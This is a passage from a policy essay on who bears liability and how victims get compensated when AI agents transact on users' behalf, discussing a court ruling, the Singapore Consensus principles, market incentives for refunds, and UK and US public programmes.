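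The law on liability is largely unsettled. The Ninth Circuit judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for agents like the Assistant. 杨 reads their decision as making liability depend on a product's design. On this reading, if the AI company's servers never connect to the other party's, the company only supplies a tool and the user is responsible. Fang Yu, a Chinese expert quoted in the report, welcomed this approach because it would spare developers excessive liability.

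That interpretation goes too far. The judges said they were not creating a legal regime for agents, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm. They also left open cases in which a company has more control over its agent. An agent that browses from its maker's own servers would present different facts. Whether a user "accessed" a website also has little to do with who should pay when an agent orders the wrong goods.

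Better records would help the courts with some of this. Chan and colleagues point out that identity binding could provide evidence that an agent made a contract for a particular principal. They also note that responsibility for one action might be shared, for example among the employee using the agent, the manager reviewing its work and the company employing both. AP2's mandates already record part of that chain of responsibility. But if the agent makes a bad $20 purchase within its limits, the mandate could count against the company by showing that it allowed the purchase.

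### An expert consensus on what is missing

The broadest recent expert assessment is the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). It came out of a meeting organised by Singapore's government in May. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, include AI companies and government institutes. The main areas in the 2025 edition were assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This area covers incident response and includes a section on infrastructure and institutions for agents.

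A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Bengio and colleagues judge that some are well enough established to have interoperable tools, while practices for multi-agent systems and their supply chains are still at the research stage. A deal between two strangers' agents falls under these less mature practices. They also say that ways of governing agents are only beginning to emerge.

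The ten principles include traceable identity, records that an auditor can check, and the ability to interrupt an agent, which would help people detect and stop harm, but none of the ten is about refunds or compensation. The summary of research priorities for agents in the economy covers testing, monitoring, defences against prompt injection and ways to trace agents, but it also leaves out what happens to the person who lost money. This may be partly because the summary was written to rank technical safety research, and compensation is mostly a legal and commercial problem.

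Alan Chan contributed to both the Singapore Consensus and the work on agent infrastructure, so the two are not fully independent. The Consensus is still useful because a large and mixed group, with members from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed that preventing harm would not be enough.

### Whether markets will supply redress

Chan and colleagues doubted that the market would supply response tools, which the businesses involved often have reason to resist. Other incentives also discourage such tools. Pausing for a user's approval makes an agent slower than a rival that doesn't pause. A platform that earns money from advertising has reason to prefer human visitors, so it may spend more on keeping agents out than on settling disputes with them.

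Chan and colleagues observe that agent IDs and communication protocols are useful only if others recognise them, whereas oversight layers and rollbacks help straight away even if few people adopt them. A single translator, for example, could offer refunds without waiting for others to do the same. The usual explanation for a missing standard, that nobody wants to adopt it first, therefore doesn't work well here. If few translators offer refunds, the more likely reason is that the benefit goes to somebody else.

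Private schemes to build trust can also fail. Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were less trustworthy than others. This makes sense if the seal was easy to get, because a dubious site gains much more from a seal than an honest site with a good reputation. A badge for "safe" agents could likewise attract the less trustworthy ones.

But sellers lose business when buyers don't trust them. Suppose the translator makes an unacceptable translation one time in twenty and promises a full refund for each one. The promise costs an average of $1 per sale, which lowers its profit per sale from $12 to $11. The translator earns more overall if the promise increases sales by more than about 9%. Many shops offer refunds for this reason, even though no law requires them to.

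Some evidence suggests that distrust is holding agents back. Bengio and colleagues call worries about reliability and security leading bottlenecks to adoption, so companies that can relieve them could make money. Chan and colleagues say that a lack of recourse could discourage useful agents, and note that secure web connections made a vast online retail market possible. But they add that the same obstacles may not deter determined criminals, so a market can have too few honest agents and still have many dishonest ones.

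Card networks are the best example for the optimistic side. US law required part of their dispute system, so the example doesn't show what markets do without regulation, but the networks' rules also protect some business buyers whom the law doesn't cover. The networks earn money when people are willing to use their cards, and they can require merchants who take the cards to accept disputes. Once the law had made the networks build a dispute system, extending it to other buyers was probably cheap.

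x402 has no party in a similar position. A facilitator that earns a tenth of a cent per payment would need the fees from 20,000 payments to cover one $20 refund, before paying anybody to judge the complaint. An escrow operator could charge more, but it would then be competing with a payment method that is almost free, and many buyers notice the price of a payment before they notice the lack of protection.

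The optimistic argument is strongest for buyers who can see what they are getting and take their business elsewhere, and much weaker for outsiders. The customer who gets hurt following the faulty manual never chose the translator, and the software maintainer never chose the agent that pestered them. No seller gains sales by promising to compensate them, so the law or whoever runs the platform has to protect them. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view about AI developers in general. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them.

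### Public programmes

Governments have begun to fund some of the missing work, but mostly the parts that come before a dispute. A concept paper on agent identity from NIST, the US standards agency, might eventually help a victim find out who ran an agent, but it is non-binding and would give the victim nowhere to complain.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the UK government, has a £50 million programme called Scaling Trust. The programme is meant to let agents coordinate, negotiate and verify things with each other securely on people's behalf. It is the public effort closest to the 2020 agenda because it treats trust between agents of different principals as a research problem in its own right. It funds research and tools, and doesn't give a company cheated out of $20 today a way to recover the money.

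Opinions differ on how soon binding rules should follow. Fang Yu, in 杨's report, would start with official guidance, published example cases and self-regulation, and turn these into law only once the industry broadly agrees. This would avoid writing laws for products that may change within a year. It would also give companies that benefit from refusing agents or refusing refunds a say in when the rules become law.
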